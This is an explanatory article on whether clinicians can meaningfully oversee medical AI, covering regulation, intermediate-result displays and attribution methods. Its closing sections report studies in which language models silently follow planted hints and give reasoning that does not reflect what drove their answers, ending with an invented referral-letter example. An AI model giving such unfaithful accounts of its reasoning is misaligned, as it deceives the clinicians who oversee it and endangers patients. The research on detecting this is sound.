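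Imaging AI has to go through the FDA, but an older survey suggests that clearance does not ensure that clinicians can see how the software reached its conclusion. In *The clinician-AI interface*, McNamara, Yi and Lotter (2024) examined 104 products that the FDA had cleared between January 2016 and October 2023 to help detect, diagnose or prioritise disease in medical images. They used the products' public summaries to record what each product showed the clinician besides its prediction.

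The products most commonly offered no explanation, largely because 59% of them were triage devices, which flag a suspicious scan so that a clinician reads it sooner. These devices give a yes-or-no flag and do not mark the finding. All 14 products for bleeding inside the skull were of this type. Among products that offered an explanation, most showed the location of the finding, such as with a box or a heatmap. Five described the finding in words, five gave measurements such as its size, and one retrieved similar cases from the training data. None showed how the image would have to change for the AI to reverse its prediction.

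With these products, the radiologist still reads the raw scan. But a flag for "suspected bleeding" does not come with an intermediate result that points to the relevant part of the image, so the radiologist has to search the whole scan. This takes longer but may make the reading more independent. Scans with no flag are a greater worry. McNamara and colleagues mention that the FDA wrote to remind clinicians that triage software for blocked brain arteries is not diagnostic and cannot rule out a blockage.

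The market has grown a great deal since the survey. *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* counts 1,614 FDA authorisations of AI-enabled devices up to June 2026, 977 of them since January 2023. Radiology accounts for 76% of the total. Lotter's team also published a newer classification, covering devices up to December 2024, which AuntMinnie's *New taxonomy clarifies function and data inputs of AI medical devices* describes. These newer counts sort devices by characteristics such as specialty, function and type of input. They do not update the 2024 figures on what clinicians see beside a prediction, and those figures may no longer hold.

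### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act classes many medical AI systems as high-risk, and a clinician's ability to review them does not exempt them. Human oversight is one of the requirements they must meet. Article 14 covers the provider, which is usually the developer, and Article 26 covers the deployer, such as a hospital.

Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people overseeing it can understand what it can and cannot do, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, and interpret its output correctly. They should also be able to stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse the output, and stop the system safely.

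A drill-down view could help with several of these, but Article 14 does not specifically require one. In the case of the flagged pause on the heart strip, a cardiologist who knows what the confidence score means, and that the network is less reliable when electrodes are loose, has much of what they need to interpret the output correctly. But they can tell whether the pause is real only by looking at the strip.

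Article 26 requires hospitals to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support", as Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues (2026) explain in *The EU AI Act*. Hospitals must also monitor the system, keep its logs and ensure that the input data are representative. Dennstädt and colleagues argue that these duties make training necessary in practice, because staff cannot override a system sensibly if they do not know how it fails. They cite an EU study in which only 26% of hospital representatives felt ready for the Act's obligations.

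The quoted list does not include time, though a hospital or a clinician could argue that "support" covers it. The FDA rules out independent review when there is too little time for it, whereas under Article 26 the hospital decides how much time is enough.

### August 2028 for medical devices

These oversight duties do not yet apply to AI in medical devices. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus Deal Reached* (2026), the original Act required stand-alone high-risk systems for the uses listed in Annex III to comply from 2 August 2026, and high-risk AI in products already under EU safety law, such as medical devices, to comply from 2 August 2027. Guidance for hospitals that gives August 2026 as the deadline is out of date, and that date never applied to most medical devices.

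An amending regulation known as the AI Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed both deadlines. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. The later date applies to most of the tools discussed here, but a few may face the earlier one because Annex III includes some health uses, such as triage of emergency patients.

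Many existing products may never have to comply. Soares (2026), in *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*, notes that under Article 111 the rules apply to systems already on the market only if someone significantly modifies them, or from 2030 if public authorities are meant to use them. A developer who sells an unchanged ECG tool to private clinics from 2027 could remain exempt from Articles 14 and 26 indefinitely.

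The requirements could also change before 2028. Industry groups wanted only device law to apply to medical devices, but the Omnibus did not make that change. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus* (2026) describes a more limited mechanism for reducing AI Act requirements where device law already has similar ones. Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026) adds that the European Commission has separately proposed making device law the primary framework.

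### Whether reviewers catch errors

Neither regime requires anyone to show that reviewers detect the AI's mistakes. In the US, a developer whose software meets the four criteria does not need FDA clearance before selling it. The FDA says developers may "in some cases" need usability testing to find out whether their software meets Criterion 4. Such a test might establish that clinicians can find and understand the information, but it need not include wrong recommendations for them to reject.

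Clearance does not establish that clinicians can catch an AI's mistakes either. For triage devices, McNamara and colleagues report that the core study tests the AI on its own. Developers of detection and diagnosis software often run studies in which radiologists read scans with and without the AI, but the main result is usually the radiologists' average accuracy, which a good AI can raise even if no one catches its mistakes.

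The public record is limited in any case. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, which covers devices cleared up to July 2023, found that many FDA decision summaries lacked basic information such as the study design. AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes* describes a newer analysis of 1,357 devices, up to December 2025, which found registered trials for only 0.3% of the radiology tools.

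In the EU, Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act require that the system allow human oversight and that the people overseeing it be fit to do so, but they set no minimum for how many errors those people should catch. Suppose two hospitals use the same software on 1,000 patients each, and it is wrong for 100 patients at each. Both have trained their staff, given them authority to override the software and bought the same drill-down view. Clinicians reject 90 of the wrong conclusions at one hospital and 20 at the other. Both hospitals could be fully compliant, and neither would know how many errors its clinicians had caught unless someone checked the software's conclusions against what later happened to the patients.

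## The case against relying on clinicians to catch AI errors

Clinician review is a poor safeguard if clinicians reject only 20 of 100 wrong AI conclusions, and critics of clinician oversight doubt that it is usually much better. Some think that thorough testing of the software protects patients better than asking clinicians to judge its explanations. Others accept that clinicians could review AI well in principle but doubt that they can on an ordinary working day. Critics also object to making clinicians responsible for errors that developers and hospitals are better placed to prevent. Raw-data views help with some of these problems much more than others.

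### Testing the software instead of explaining it

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, concluded that the explanation methods of the time were unlikely to make clinicians trust AI, show how it reached its decisions or reduce bias when those decisions were about individual patients. They cautioned against requiring explanations for clinical AI and called for rigorous internal and external validation instead. Internal validation tests a model on data held back from training, usually from the same hospitals, and external validation tests it on patients from elsewhere.

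Supporters of this view point out that medicine often relies on treatments that have been tested but not explained. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked. Convincing explanations have also done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much breast tissue as possible would stop the cancer from returning, until clinical trials showed that this was false. Doctors' own judgements are hard to inspect too, since the reasons they give afterwards may not be what led to the decision. Supporters therefore argue that rejecting a more accurate model because it is opaque will harm patients.

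A well-known neural network for pneumonia is a difficult case for both sides. It predicted a lower risk of death for people with asthma than for the general population, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment kept many of them alive. Using the score to decide who could safely go home would have endangered them. The researchers preferred a less accurate model whose weights they could read and correct.

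Supporters of validation reply that the prediction was correct for patients who receive standard care, and that it should not be used to answer a different question. They would restrict each model to the tasks for which it has passed tests, much as regulators approve a drug for particular conditions. That rule is sensible, but someone still has to notice that predicting who will die is a different task from predicting who needs intensive care. An accuracy test on past patients would not have revealed the danger, because the low scores were accurate for those patients.

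*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even an approximate explanation can improve the combined accuracy of clinicians and AI and help clinicians justify their decisions. Some researchers also argue that a less accurate model can be better for patients if clinicians understand it well enough to use it properly.

Most of this dispute is about the process check. Much less of it applies to raw data such as the heart strip, which is useful whether or not anyone can explain the network. Validation can't replace the strip, because even if tests found that the network is right about 95% of the pauses it reports, tonight's pause could be one of the other 5%.

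### When review lowers accuracy

A clinician who catches an AI's errors can still make the results worse by overturning correct answers. Suppose an AI answers a yes-or-no question for 1,000 patients and gets 950 right. A clinician catches 30 of the 50 errors but also overturns 38 of the 950 correct answers. That leaves 942 correct answers, eight fewer than the AI achieved alone.

In general, let *e* be the AI's error rate, *c* the share of its errors that the reviewer catches, and *f* the share of its correct answers that the reviewer overturns. Review improves accuracy only if *c* × *e* is greater than *f* × (1 − *e*). With *e* at 5% and *c* at 60%, the reviewer must overturn fewer than about 3.2% of the correct answers. If the AI's error rate falls to 1%, the limit falls to about 0.6%. (This treats all mistakes as equally serious, which they are not. Missing a dangerous pause is worse than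 ordering an unnecessary second recording.)

There is some evidence that relying on clinicians to catch AI errors is a problem. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) reports that, on complex medical reasoning tasks, AI systems alone can outperform people who have access to the same systems. It adds that the studies behind this finding do not reflect the breadth of clinical practice, and that many participants had never used advanced generative AI.

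The same formula also supports reviewing low-confidence cases. If the AI is wrong in 40 of 100 such cases, the reviewer described above would catch 24 errors and overturn only two or three correct answers. The benefit depends on whether the error rate in low-confidence cases is really that high.

### The thyroid nodule and the working day

*Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., 2026) describes an endocrinologist who examines a patient's thyroid with ultrasound and judges a nodule to be a benign cyst, but an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious for cancer. If the doctor accepts the flag, the patient may receive unnecessary and possibly harmful care. If the doctor overrides it, they have to document the decision, justify not doing a biopsy and reassure the patient. They may also face liability for a delayed diagnosis if the AI is right.

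The endocrinologist has already looked at the raw data and reached a conclusion, so a button that opens the ultrasound image would add little. An intermediate result, such as the software's outline of the nodule, might help more. If the software had outlined a neighbouring structure instead, the doctor could see the mistake and record it as a reason for the override. Without such evidence, agreeing with the AI may be easier, even for a doctor who is fairly sure it is wrong.

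Toro-Tobon and colleagues call it a "fragile assumption" that clinicians can reliably correct errors from complex AI systems while caring for patients. Many clinicians already work at the limits of their time and attention. Suppose a cardiologist receives 120 AI conclusions a day and needs one minute to check the data behind each. Checking them all would take two hours. Checking only the 12 with low certainty would take a more realistic 12 minutes but would leave the other 108 unchecked.

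Attention is a problem even when there is enough time. If the AI is wrong once in 200 cases and the cardiologist checks 20 a day, they will see one error about every ten working days. In a brief on AI and diagnostic safety, the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality warns that when AI rarely errs, clinicians may become less vigilant and miss the errors that do occur. They may also examine an output less carefully when it agrees with what they already suspect.

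*As AI identifies more at-risk patients, health systems face a capacity challenge*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports similar points made by two hospital executives at an April 2026 meeting. Michael Pfeffer, chief information and digital officer of Stanford Health Care, considered it neither feasible nor necessary to have a human in the loop in every instance. He did not expect physicians, who increasingly trust AI, to check every summary and citation. Sri Adusumalli, chief health information officer of Penn Medicine, said that "we humans are terrible at vigilance of algorithms" and that there are not enough humans for the task anyway.

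These are opinions from people who run large health systems, not measurements. Pfeffer's point about trust is more useful as a prediction of what physicians will do than as a reason to think checking is unnecessary. His example of where a human becomes critical, giving fluids to a deteriorating patient, involves acting on the AI's finding rather than checking it.

Abulibdeh and colleagues (2026) go further in *Who's really in the loop?*, describing human oversight as more "symbolic reassurance" than real protection. They mention the same pressures on clinicians and add that in many low- and middle-income countries, clinicians have very large patient loads and few diagnostic resources. They argue that a system that depends on a human always being available is unrealistic in such places and may even increase the risk.

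They also argue that a single reviewer will miss harms to people who belong to several disadvantaged groups at once. Suppose an AI is wrong for 5% of patients overall but for 15% of older women from one ethnic minority, who make up 2% of a clinic's patients. A doctor who sees 1,000 patients will see 20 of these women, and the AI will be wrong for about three of them instead of the one expected at the overall rate. Nobody could reliably notice a pattern in two extra errors, so this problem, like the insulin system's lower accuracy for some ethnic groups, can only be detected in data from many patients.

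### Responsibility for developers and hospitals

Even a clinician who reviews every case carefully can't fix most of what causes AI errors. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* gives the example of endoscopists, who cannot inspect the training data, change an update or independently detect that their patients or equipment no longer match the training data. It therefore proposes that developers validate updates and document limitations, hospitals test the software locally and monitor it, and clinicians interpret the output for each patient.

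In *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI* (2026), the law professor W. Nicholson Price II writes that regulators and hospitals can do some of the work of ensuring that AI is safe, but leave much of it to individual clinicians. He thinks clinicians are poorly prepared for this burden and that giving them final responsibility does not fit modern medical practice. Toro-Tobon and colleagues also object that the current approach shifts responsibility for safety from developers to doctors. Abulibdeh and colleagues want liability to move to the organisations that design and deploy the tools, and want communities to have the power to suspend harmful systems.

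This objection differs from the complaint by Hussain and colleagues that clinicians take the blame for AI they cannot inspect. That complaint is a reason to give clinicians better access to the data, but Price and Abulibdeh would still object if every clinician had perfect access. A developer might even use a raw-data view as a reason to leave the checking to clinicians.

Different kinds of responsibility are also easy to confuse. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* separates legal liability from the clinician's duty to review, the hospital's duty to monitor and the vendor's duty to keep the product accurate. A hospital could be liable for an error even though the cardiologist still had a duty to look at the ECG strip. Liability could therefore move away from clinicians without ending clinical review.

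### How the public judged hospitals

Public opinion about responsibility depends partly on how the doctor and the AI work together. *Public reactions to hospitals after adverse events involving AI* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments on this. In the first, 299 people, nearly all in the UK, gave their reactions to a hospital after an adverse event (an injury caused by medical care rather than by disease). The hospital's average responsibility score was 5.80 when only AI was involved, 5.10 when a doctor and AI were both involved and 4.67 when only a doctor was.

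The second experiment, with 602 people, compared three ways for a doctor and an AI to work together. Cambridge Judge Business School, where Kim works, defines them. In autonomous collaboration, the AI does the main task and the doctor has only a limited oversight role. In sequential collaboration, the AI produces an output, then the doctor reviews or builds on it. In interactive collaboration, the doctor makes an independent assessment and integrates the AI's input.

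| Who was involved | Hospital's responsibility | Likelihood of complaint | Likelihood of legal action |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI only | 5.59 | 5.43 | 4.62 |
| Autonomous collaboration | 5.68 | 5.49 | 4.64 |
| Sequential collaboration | 5.38 | 5.20 | 4.34 |
| Interactive collaboration | 4.87 | 4.65 | 4.09 |
| Doctor only | 4.82 | 4.43 | 3.72 |

Sequential review did not differ significantly from AI alone on responsibility, complaints or legal action. Interactive collaboration led to significantly lower scores than AI alone for responsibility and complaints, but the result for legal action was inconclusive (*p* = 0.068). Responsibility scores differed by 0.51 between sequential review and interactive collaboration, and the published confidence intervals suggest that chance alone would rarely produce this difference.

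A drill-down view that opens from an AI conclusion fits the sequential arrangement, because the doctor sees the AI's answer first. To make it interactive, a hospital could have the cardiologist read the strip before the word "pause" appears. That would take more time but give the cardiologist a chance to form an independent opinion.

These experiments measured only reactions to the hospital. People may have blamed the hospital less in the interactive case because they blamed the doctor more, the outcome Toro-Tobon and colleagues fear. Surveys make this plausible. *From Assistance to Autonomy* reports that the public mostly holds physicians responsible for harm in AI-assisted care, while physicians more often hold developers and institutions responsible. It also mentions research in which mock jurors did not judge clinicians more harshly for following AI advice that matched the standard of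 care.

The experiments cannot show whether interactive review prevents errors, because the patient had already been harmed in every version. The business school suggests that hospitals may benefit from presenting AI as part of a collaborative process. If this presentation alone reduces blame, a hospital has a reason to advertise its doctors' involvement whether or not they catch errors.

### Four conditions for useful review

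Some researchers accept much of this criticism but think review can still work. Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* summarises a 2026 commentary by Davy van de Sande, Nicoleta Economou-Zavlanos and Michel van Genderen, who say clinicians need knowledge of the system, time to assess its outputs, authority to challenge its recommendations and the practical ability to intervene. The commentary proposes building these conditions into every stage from procurement to decommissioning, so that safety does not depend on individual vigilance.

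A drill-down view gives clinicians only a small part of what they need to know to catch AI errors. The cardiologist can see this patient's heartbeats but also needs to know how the network usually fails. For image-analysis tools, *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight* lists validated performance, known failure modes and the populations in the training data as the minimum clinicians should know. A developer could put a summary of these beside the heartbeat strip, much like the disclosures the FDA recommends.

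A raw-data view can save time by opening the recording at the right eight seconds, but the cardiologist still needs a free minute to read them. Yu (2026), in *Preventive governance for patient-centred medical AI*, calls this condition "cognitive space". A minute between two interruptions may not provide it. A badly designed view could add to the problem by adding clicks and charts to every case.

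Authority has to come from the hospital, and EU law will require hospitals to give it to the people who oversee high-risk AI. But formal permission might not have helped the endocrinologist much, because they were already free to override the AI. The extra work and the risk of blame discouraged them. A hospital could reduce both by making an override as easy to record as an acceptance and by supporting doctors who give a reasonable explanation. The raw-data view could help a little by saving the relevant image with the doctor's note.

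Whether the cardiologist can intervene depends on how the view connects to the rest of the system. If they can change "pause" to "artifact" on the screen and the report updates before anyone acts on it, the view largely makes intervention possible. If the screen is read-only, or the report has already gone to the surgeon who implants pacemakers, they can see the error but may be unable to stop its effects. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* adds that clinicians must be able to keep working safely when the system is unavailable, which no screen within that system can ensure.

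### The facts in dispute

Supporters and critics of clinician review could agree on all four conditions and still disagree about how many errors clinicians would catch. That depends on several factual questions:

- Can clinicians tell whether an intermediate result, such as a beat label or a tissue outline, is correct?
- Can a person see in the data the features that the model used?
- Does the view include the evidence that would reveal an error, including findings that the AI missed?
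- Are the cases with low confidence scores the ones that the AI gets wrong?
- Do clinicians who can open the data reject more wrong conclusions than clinicians who cannot, without also rejecting more correct ones?

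## Whether the intermediate results can be checked

A cardiologist can check a beat label by looking at the spike beneath it. If the label is wrong, the reported pause is probably wrong too, because the software calculates the pause from the beat times. Clinicians can use an intermediate result to check how an AI reached its conclusion only if they can compare the result with the raw data and the conclusion depends on it. If the conclusion doesn't depend on the result, confirming the result doesn't show how the AI reached its conclusion.

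Developers can test whether the conclusion depends on an intermediate result by changing that result and seeing whether the conclusion changes. Clinicians can rarely do this from their own screens, so they need someone else to have done it.

### Tissue maps from an eye scan

*Clinically applicable deep learning for diagnosis and referral in retinal disease* (De Fauw, Ledsam and colleagues, 2018) describes a system built by the AI company DeepMind and Moorfields Eye Hospital in London. Its accuracy figures are out of date, but its design is still a clear example of how to make intermediate results checkable. Two neural networks work one after the other on an OCT scan, a three-dimensional image of the retina made with near-infrared light.

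The tissue network labels each point in the scan as one of 15 types, including healthy layers, signs of disease and image artefacts. It learnt from 877 scans in which people had outlined the tissues by hand on about three of the 128 slices. The referral network uses the resulting tissue map instead of the scan to estimate the probability of each diagnosis and suggest one of four referrals: urgent, semi-urgent, routine or observation only. It learnt from 14,884 tissue maps from patients whose diagnosis and correct referral were known.

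The system suggested the wrong referral for 5.5% of 997 new patients. The two best of eight human experts were wrong for 6.7% and 6.8% when they saw only the scans. De Fauw and colleagues also trained a network to go straight from scan to referral, and it had the same 5.5% error rate, so the map did not make the system less accurate.

An eye specialist can check the map because it contains the same outlines a specialist would draw. The viewer shows a slice of the scan beside its map, along with charts of each tissue's thickness. In some unclear regions, several tissue types are plausible, so the system uses five copies of the tissue network. These tend to agree where the image is clear and differ where it isn't. The clinician can switch between their maps.

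A test with an unfamiliar scanner showed that the referral depends on the map. When the researchers gave the system 116 scans from another manufacturer's device, its error rate rose to 46.6%. The tissue network had labelled the unfamiliar texture as extra layers of retina, and its five maps differed widely. They then retrained the tissue network with 152 scans from the new device and left the referral network unchanged. The error rate fell to 3.4%, or four patients out of 116. Clinicians who opened the faulty maps would probably have noticed the problem without knowing anything about neural networks, although nobody tested this.

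### What a correct map leaves unchecked

The system can suggest the wrong referral even when every outline on the map is right, because the referral network still has to distinguish between possible causes of what the map shows. For example, the map may correctly show fluid under the retina, and the system may suggest a routine referral. That would be right if the fluid came from central serous retinopathy, which Moorfields classes as routine, but wrong if it came from abnormal blood vessels, which need an urgent referral.

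The clinician can check the conclusion by interpreting the scan independently. This can be difficult, since the eight experts agreed on only 63.5% of cases even when they also had a photograph of the retina and the patient's notes. The clinician can check the process only as far as the map because the viewer, like the heart strip, doesn't show which features led the network to its answer.

The map also leaves out some information in the scan. It gives each point a single label, so it can't record, for example, how inflamed a tissue is. De Fauw and colleagues acknowledge that the design may not suit diseases for which the map lacks necessary information. A clinician who checks only the map's outlines would not notice what is missing.

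### Similar cases for a brain-wave pattern

Another kind of intermediate result is a past case that resembles the current one. In *Improving Clinician Performance in Classifying EEG Patterns on the Ictal–Interictal Injury Continuum*, Barnett, Guo and colleagues (2024) describe a system they built for electroencephalograms (EEGs), which record the brain's electrical activity. It sorts recordings from intensive care into seizures, four seizure-like patterns and "other".

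A neural network converts the new recording into a list of 1,275 numbers. The system compares this list with the lists for its prototypes, which are real recordings that at least 20 experts had labelled. It gives each prototype a similarity score and multiplies the score by the prototype's "affinity" for each pattern, which is how strongly the prototype counts towards that pattern. It then adds up the results for each pattern and uses softmax to convert the totals into probabilities.

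A screenshot in the paper shows three prototypes for one recording:

| Similarity | Affinity | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| 0.911 | 0.430 | 0.392 |
| 0.900 | 0.371 | 0.334 |
| 0.760 | 0.548 | 0.417 |

The least similar prototype contributed the most because it had the highest affinity. A clinician can look at each prototype beside the patient's EEG, see how the experts voted on it, and redo the multiplication. Barnett and colleagues claim that the explanation has "perfect fidelity" to the model's decision-making. That is true of this arithmetic, because the system calculates its answer this way.

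However, the paper acknowledges that only the final steps are interpretable. The clinician has to guess how much the height of the waves or the distance between peaks contributed to a similarity score of 0.911. Two recordings might score as similar partly because the same bedside equipment caused interference in both. A prototype that looks nothing like the patient's EEG would be a useful warning, but a close visual match doesn't show that the model scored it highly for the right reason.

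Eight people who were not EEG experts classified 100 recordings with and without the AI's help. Their average accuracy was 47% without it and 71% with it. The AI showed them its prediction as well as a similar case, so the prediction alone might have produced most of the improvement. The researchers also chose recordings on which experts largely agreed, rather than the ambiguous ones for which clinicians would most need to check the AI.

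### Movements behind a TDScreen score

TDScreen is a newer tool that links its conclusion to visible findings. It screens video for tardive dyskinesia, involuntary movements, often of the mouth and tongue, that antipsychotic drugs can cause. Clinicians usually rate these movements on the Abnormal Involuntary Movement Scale (AIMS), which adds severity scores for seven body regions to give a total from 0 to 28.

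According to Videra Health's *Don't Take the AI's Word for It* (2026), earlier versions of the company's tool only rated risk as low, moderate or high. The new version predicts an AIMS score and ranks the movements it detected, showing the body region and severity of each. Clicking on a movement opens the video at the second it occurred. The company says a clinician can confirm or reject a flagged tongue movement this way in a second or two. That is plausible, but the article gives no data on how many false flags clinicians reject.

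The company also says that peer-reviewed research found the underlying detection at least as good as trained raters. *Detecting Tardive Dyskinesia Using Video-Based Artificial Intelligence* (Sterns, Hughes and colleagues, 2025) reports that research, and several of its authors work for Videra Health or own shares in it. In data from 351 people taking antipsychotics, the model detected 82% of the people raters had judged to have tardive dyskinesia and correctly ruled it out in 82% of the others.

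The comparison with raters is less impressive than the company suggests. The study measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The raters' kappa was 0.37 at first and 0.57 after they discussed their differences. The model's was 0.51 on the same data and 0.61 with the full dataset. The model beat the raters' initial score on the same data, but it needed the full dataset to beat their score after discussion.

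In *Cross-Dataset Evaluation of an Automated Video-Based Model for Detecting Tardive Dyskinesia*, Trosch, Sterns and colleagues (2026) tested an updated model on 69 videos filmed for another purpose. The model's overall area under the curve (AUC) was 0.854. AUC is the probability that the model scores a random person with the condition higher than a random person without it, so 0.5 is chance. The AUC was 0.87 to 0.95 for tongue movements, depending on severity, but only 0.51 to 0.63 for eye movements, perhaps because of normal blinking. A clinician who can check only a few flags should therefore probably start with those for eye movements.

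The total score is harder to check than the individual movements. In this test, about 95% of predictions should fall within 6.3 points of the clinician's rating, so a predicted score of 10 could correspond to a rating from about 4 to 16. With a few clicks, a clinician could confirm that the tongue movements are real, but not whether the total should be 6 or 14.

It is also unclear how closely the score depends on the listed movements. The model in the 2025 study predicts the total for all seven regions but does not directly assess the legs and feet, and it also processes sound. Some of the score could therefore come from signals that a list of movements would leave out. The 2026 paper describes the final score as an aggregate of regional assessments. If so, that score depends more closely on the listed movements. Neither study removed a detected movement to see whether the score fell, as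 the eye researchers in effect did when they corrected the map. A clinician who rejects two flags out of five therefore doesn't know how much of the score to reject with them.

### How attributions are computed

Tissue maps, prototypes and detected movements are findings that clinicians could recognise without an AI, but an attribution is a claim about the AI itself. The software usually calculates it after the model has reached its conclusion, so the conclusion can't depend on the attribution. Its value therefore depends entirely on whether it describes the model correctly.

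Grad-CAM is a common method for producing heat maps. An image network reduces a picture to a set of coarse grids, each of which responds to a different visual pattern. Grad-CAM weights each grid by how much the score for a diagnosis, such as pneumonia, would rise if the grid's values rose slightly. Suppose grid A has a weight of 0.5 and grid B has a weight of −0.25. In a cell where A's value is 3 and B's is 2, the heat is 3 × 0.5 − 2 × 0.25 = 1. Grad-CAM repeats this for every cell, sets negative results to zero and stretches the resulting grid over the picture. If the grid is seven cells wide and the X-ray is 1,000 pixels wide, each cell spans about 143 pixels, so the smooth red patch on the screen looks much more precise than the calculation behind it.

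For a table of laboratory results, a popular method is SHAP, which borrows a formula for dividing winnings fairly among players in a game. Suppose a model predicts these risks of death for a patient:

| What the model knows | Predicted risk |
|---|---|
| Neither result | 20% |
| Albumin only | 35% |
| Inflammation marker only | 30% |
| Both results | 60% |

Albumin adds 15 percentage points if it comes first and 30 if it comes second. SHAP averages the two and gives albumin 22.5 points. By the same method, the inflammation marker gets 17.5, and together they account for the rise from 20% to 60%.

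A bar chart of these two numbers hides a clinically important interaction. The results add 15 and 10 points separately but 40 together, so 15 points come from the combination, and SHAP splits those equally between the two results. The scores also depend on how the software simulates leaving out a result. It often substitutes values from other patients, and different substitutes give different scores. With 33 measurements, as in AICare's kidney model, there are more than eight billion combinations, so the software usually has to estimate the scores.

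LIME makes many slightly altered copies of the input, measures how the model's predictions change, and fits a simple formula to the results. Barnett and colleagues point out that different attribution methods often give conflicting explanations of the same model's output for the same sample. A clinician who sees only one explanation would not know whether others conflict with it.

Clinicians face the same problem with all three methods. As with AICare's importance percentages, they can use the record to check the patient's albumin level but not whether albumin deserves 22.5 points. A radiologist can look for pneumonia under a heat map's red patch, but finding it there doesn't show that the model used it.

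### Tests of heat maps

Researchers can test heat maps in ways that clinicians can't. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random ones. This destroys what the network has learnt, so a map that reflects that learning should change a great deal. Maps from some methods barely changed, and seemed to trace edges in the picture whatever the weights were. Maps from other methods, including Grad-CAM, did change.

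Two later studies tested saliency maps on chest X-rays. *Assessing the Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (Arun et al., 2021) examined whether maps from eight methods marked the abnormality, responded to changes in the network's weights, and stayed consistent after retraining. Every method failed at least one test. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta et al., 2022) compared seven methods with radiologists at locating findings. Grad-CAM was generally the best of the seven, but it still did worse than the radiologists.

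A map that doesn't depend on the network's weights cannot faithfully explain what the network learnt. A map that marks the wrong place might misrepresent a network that used the right place, or it might accurately represent one that used the wrong place. A radiologist who sees red outside the lung therefore has a reason to distrust the display or the model, but can't tell which.

All three studies tested image classifiers that are now old, and newer models might score differently. But better localisation alone would not make the maps enough to check the model's process. Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, note that methods such as SHAP and LIME can highlight the features that most influenced a prediction without showing what the model has learnt to associate with them. Even a perfect map that marks a patch of lung would not show whether the model responded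 to the patch's brightness, texture or shape.

### A language model's written reasoning

Large language models can produce explanations in sentences, which are much easier to read than a heat map. A model often writes out its reasoning before its answer, so the written reasoning can affect the answer. But the answer need not depend on it, because the model can also draw directly on the question.

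Researchers usually test this by adding a hint to a question and checking whether the model changes its answer and mentions the hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 openly available reasoning models this way on 498 general multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the answer, the model's reasoning acknowledged the hint in 39.7% to 89.9% of cases, depending on the model family. A clinician therefore can't assume that the disclosure rate of one model applies to another.

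Afolabi and colleagues ran a medical version with 100 questions in the style of the US licensing exam and three leading commercial models of 2025, adding a line such as "Hint: The correct answer is option B." These are the results when the hint was wrong:

| Model | Correct without a hint | Chose the wrong hinted answer | Mentioned the hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 92% | 74% | Almost never |
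| Claude 4.1 Opus | 86% | 80% | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89% | 85% | Almost never |

Most of these wrong answers must have come from the hint, because the models got so few questions wrong without it. Following a hint can be reasonable, since the user might know something the model doesn't. But someone reading the explanation usually wouldn't have known that the hint was involved.

A second experiment by the same team is less conclusive. They blanked out, one at a time, the parts of the question that the model had cited in its reasoning, and the answer changed only about 10% of the time. But an unchanged answer can be reasonable, since a patient with five typical signs of appendicitis probably still has appendicitis if one of them is hidden. They also report that blanking out a step corrected wrong answers at a higher rate than it spoiled right ones. For ChatGPT-5, those rates are based on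 eight wrong answers and 92 right ones, and its overall accuracy fell by two percentage points.

Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, changed clinical details in medical questions, such as the patient's age or the severity of the illness. In one example, they changed "acute mountain sickness" to "chronic mountain sickness". The model still discussed the acute form in its reasoning and recommended the same drug. In 72.9% of cases across 11 open models, the reasoning did not reflect the change and the answer stayed the same.

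This figure needs careful reading because keeping the original answer was usually not a mistake. Two clinicians reviewed 197 of the edited questions and found that answer still defensible in 98.5% of them. Good reasoning might also leave out a change that doesn't matter. The stronger evidence is that accuracy stayed roughly the same when the written reasoning was corrupted or when none was requested. In the eye-scan system, by contrast, correcting the tissue map reduced the error rate from 46.6% to 3.4%, so its results depended on the intermediate step far more than these models' answers depended on their written reasoning. Most of the models were small, though, and the result may not hold for larger ones that reason at length.

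### Sound arguments that hide the reason

In an invented case, a woman becomes breathless a week after knee surgery. She has a fast pulse, low oxygen, a mild fever and a cough. Her referral letter says "suspected clot on the lung", and a language model agrees, citing the recent surgery, the pulse and the oxygen level. The hospital doctor finds all three in the record, considers the argument medically sound and orders a scan. The scan shows a clot, so the AI passes the conclusion check.

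Suppose the letter had said "suspected pneumonia", and the model had agreed with that too, citing the fever, the cough and the oxygen level. Those facts are also in the record, and that argument is also reasonable. But the referring doctor's suspicion determined the answer in both versions, and the model never mentioned it, so the model fails the process check even though every sentence it wrote was true.

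The doctor may believe that two independent opinions support the diagnosis when there is only one. If the referring doctor is wrong about the next patient, the model will probably produce an equally convincing argument for the same mistake.

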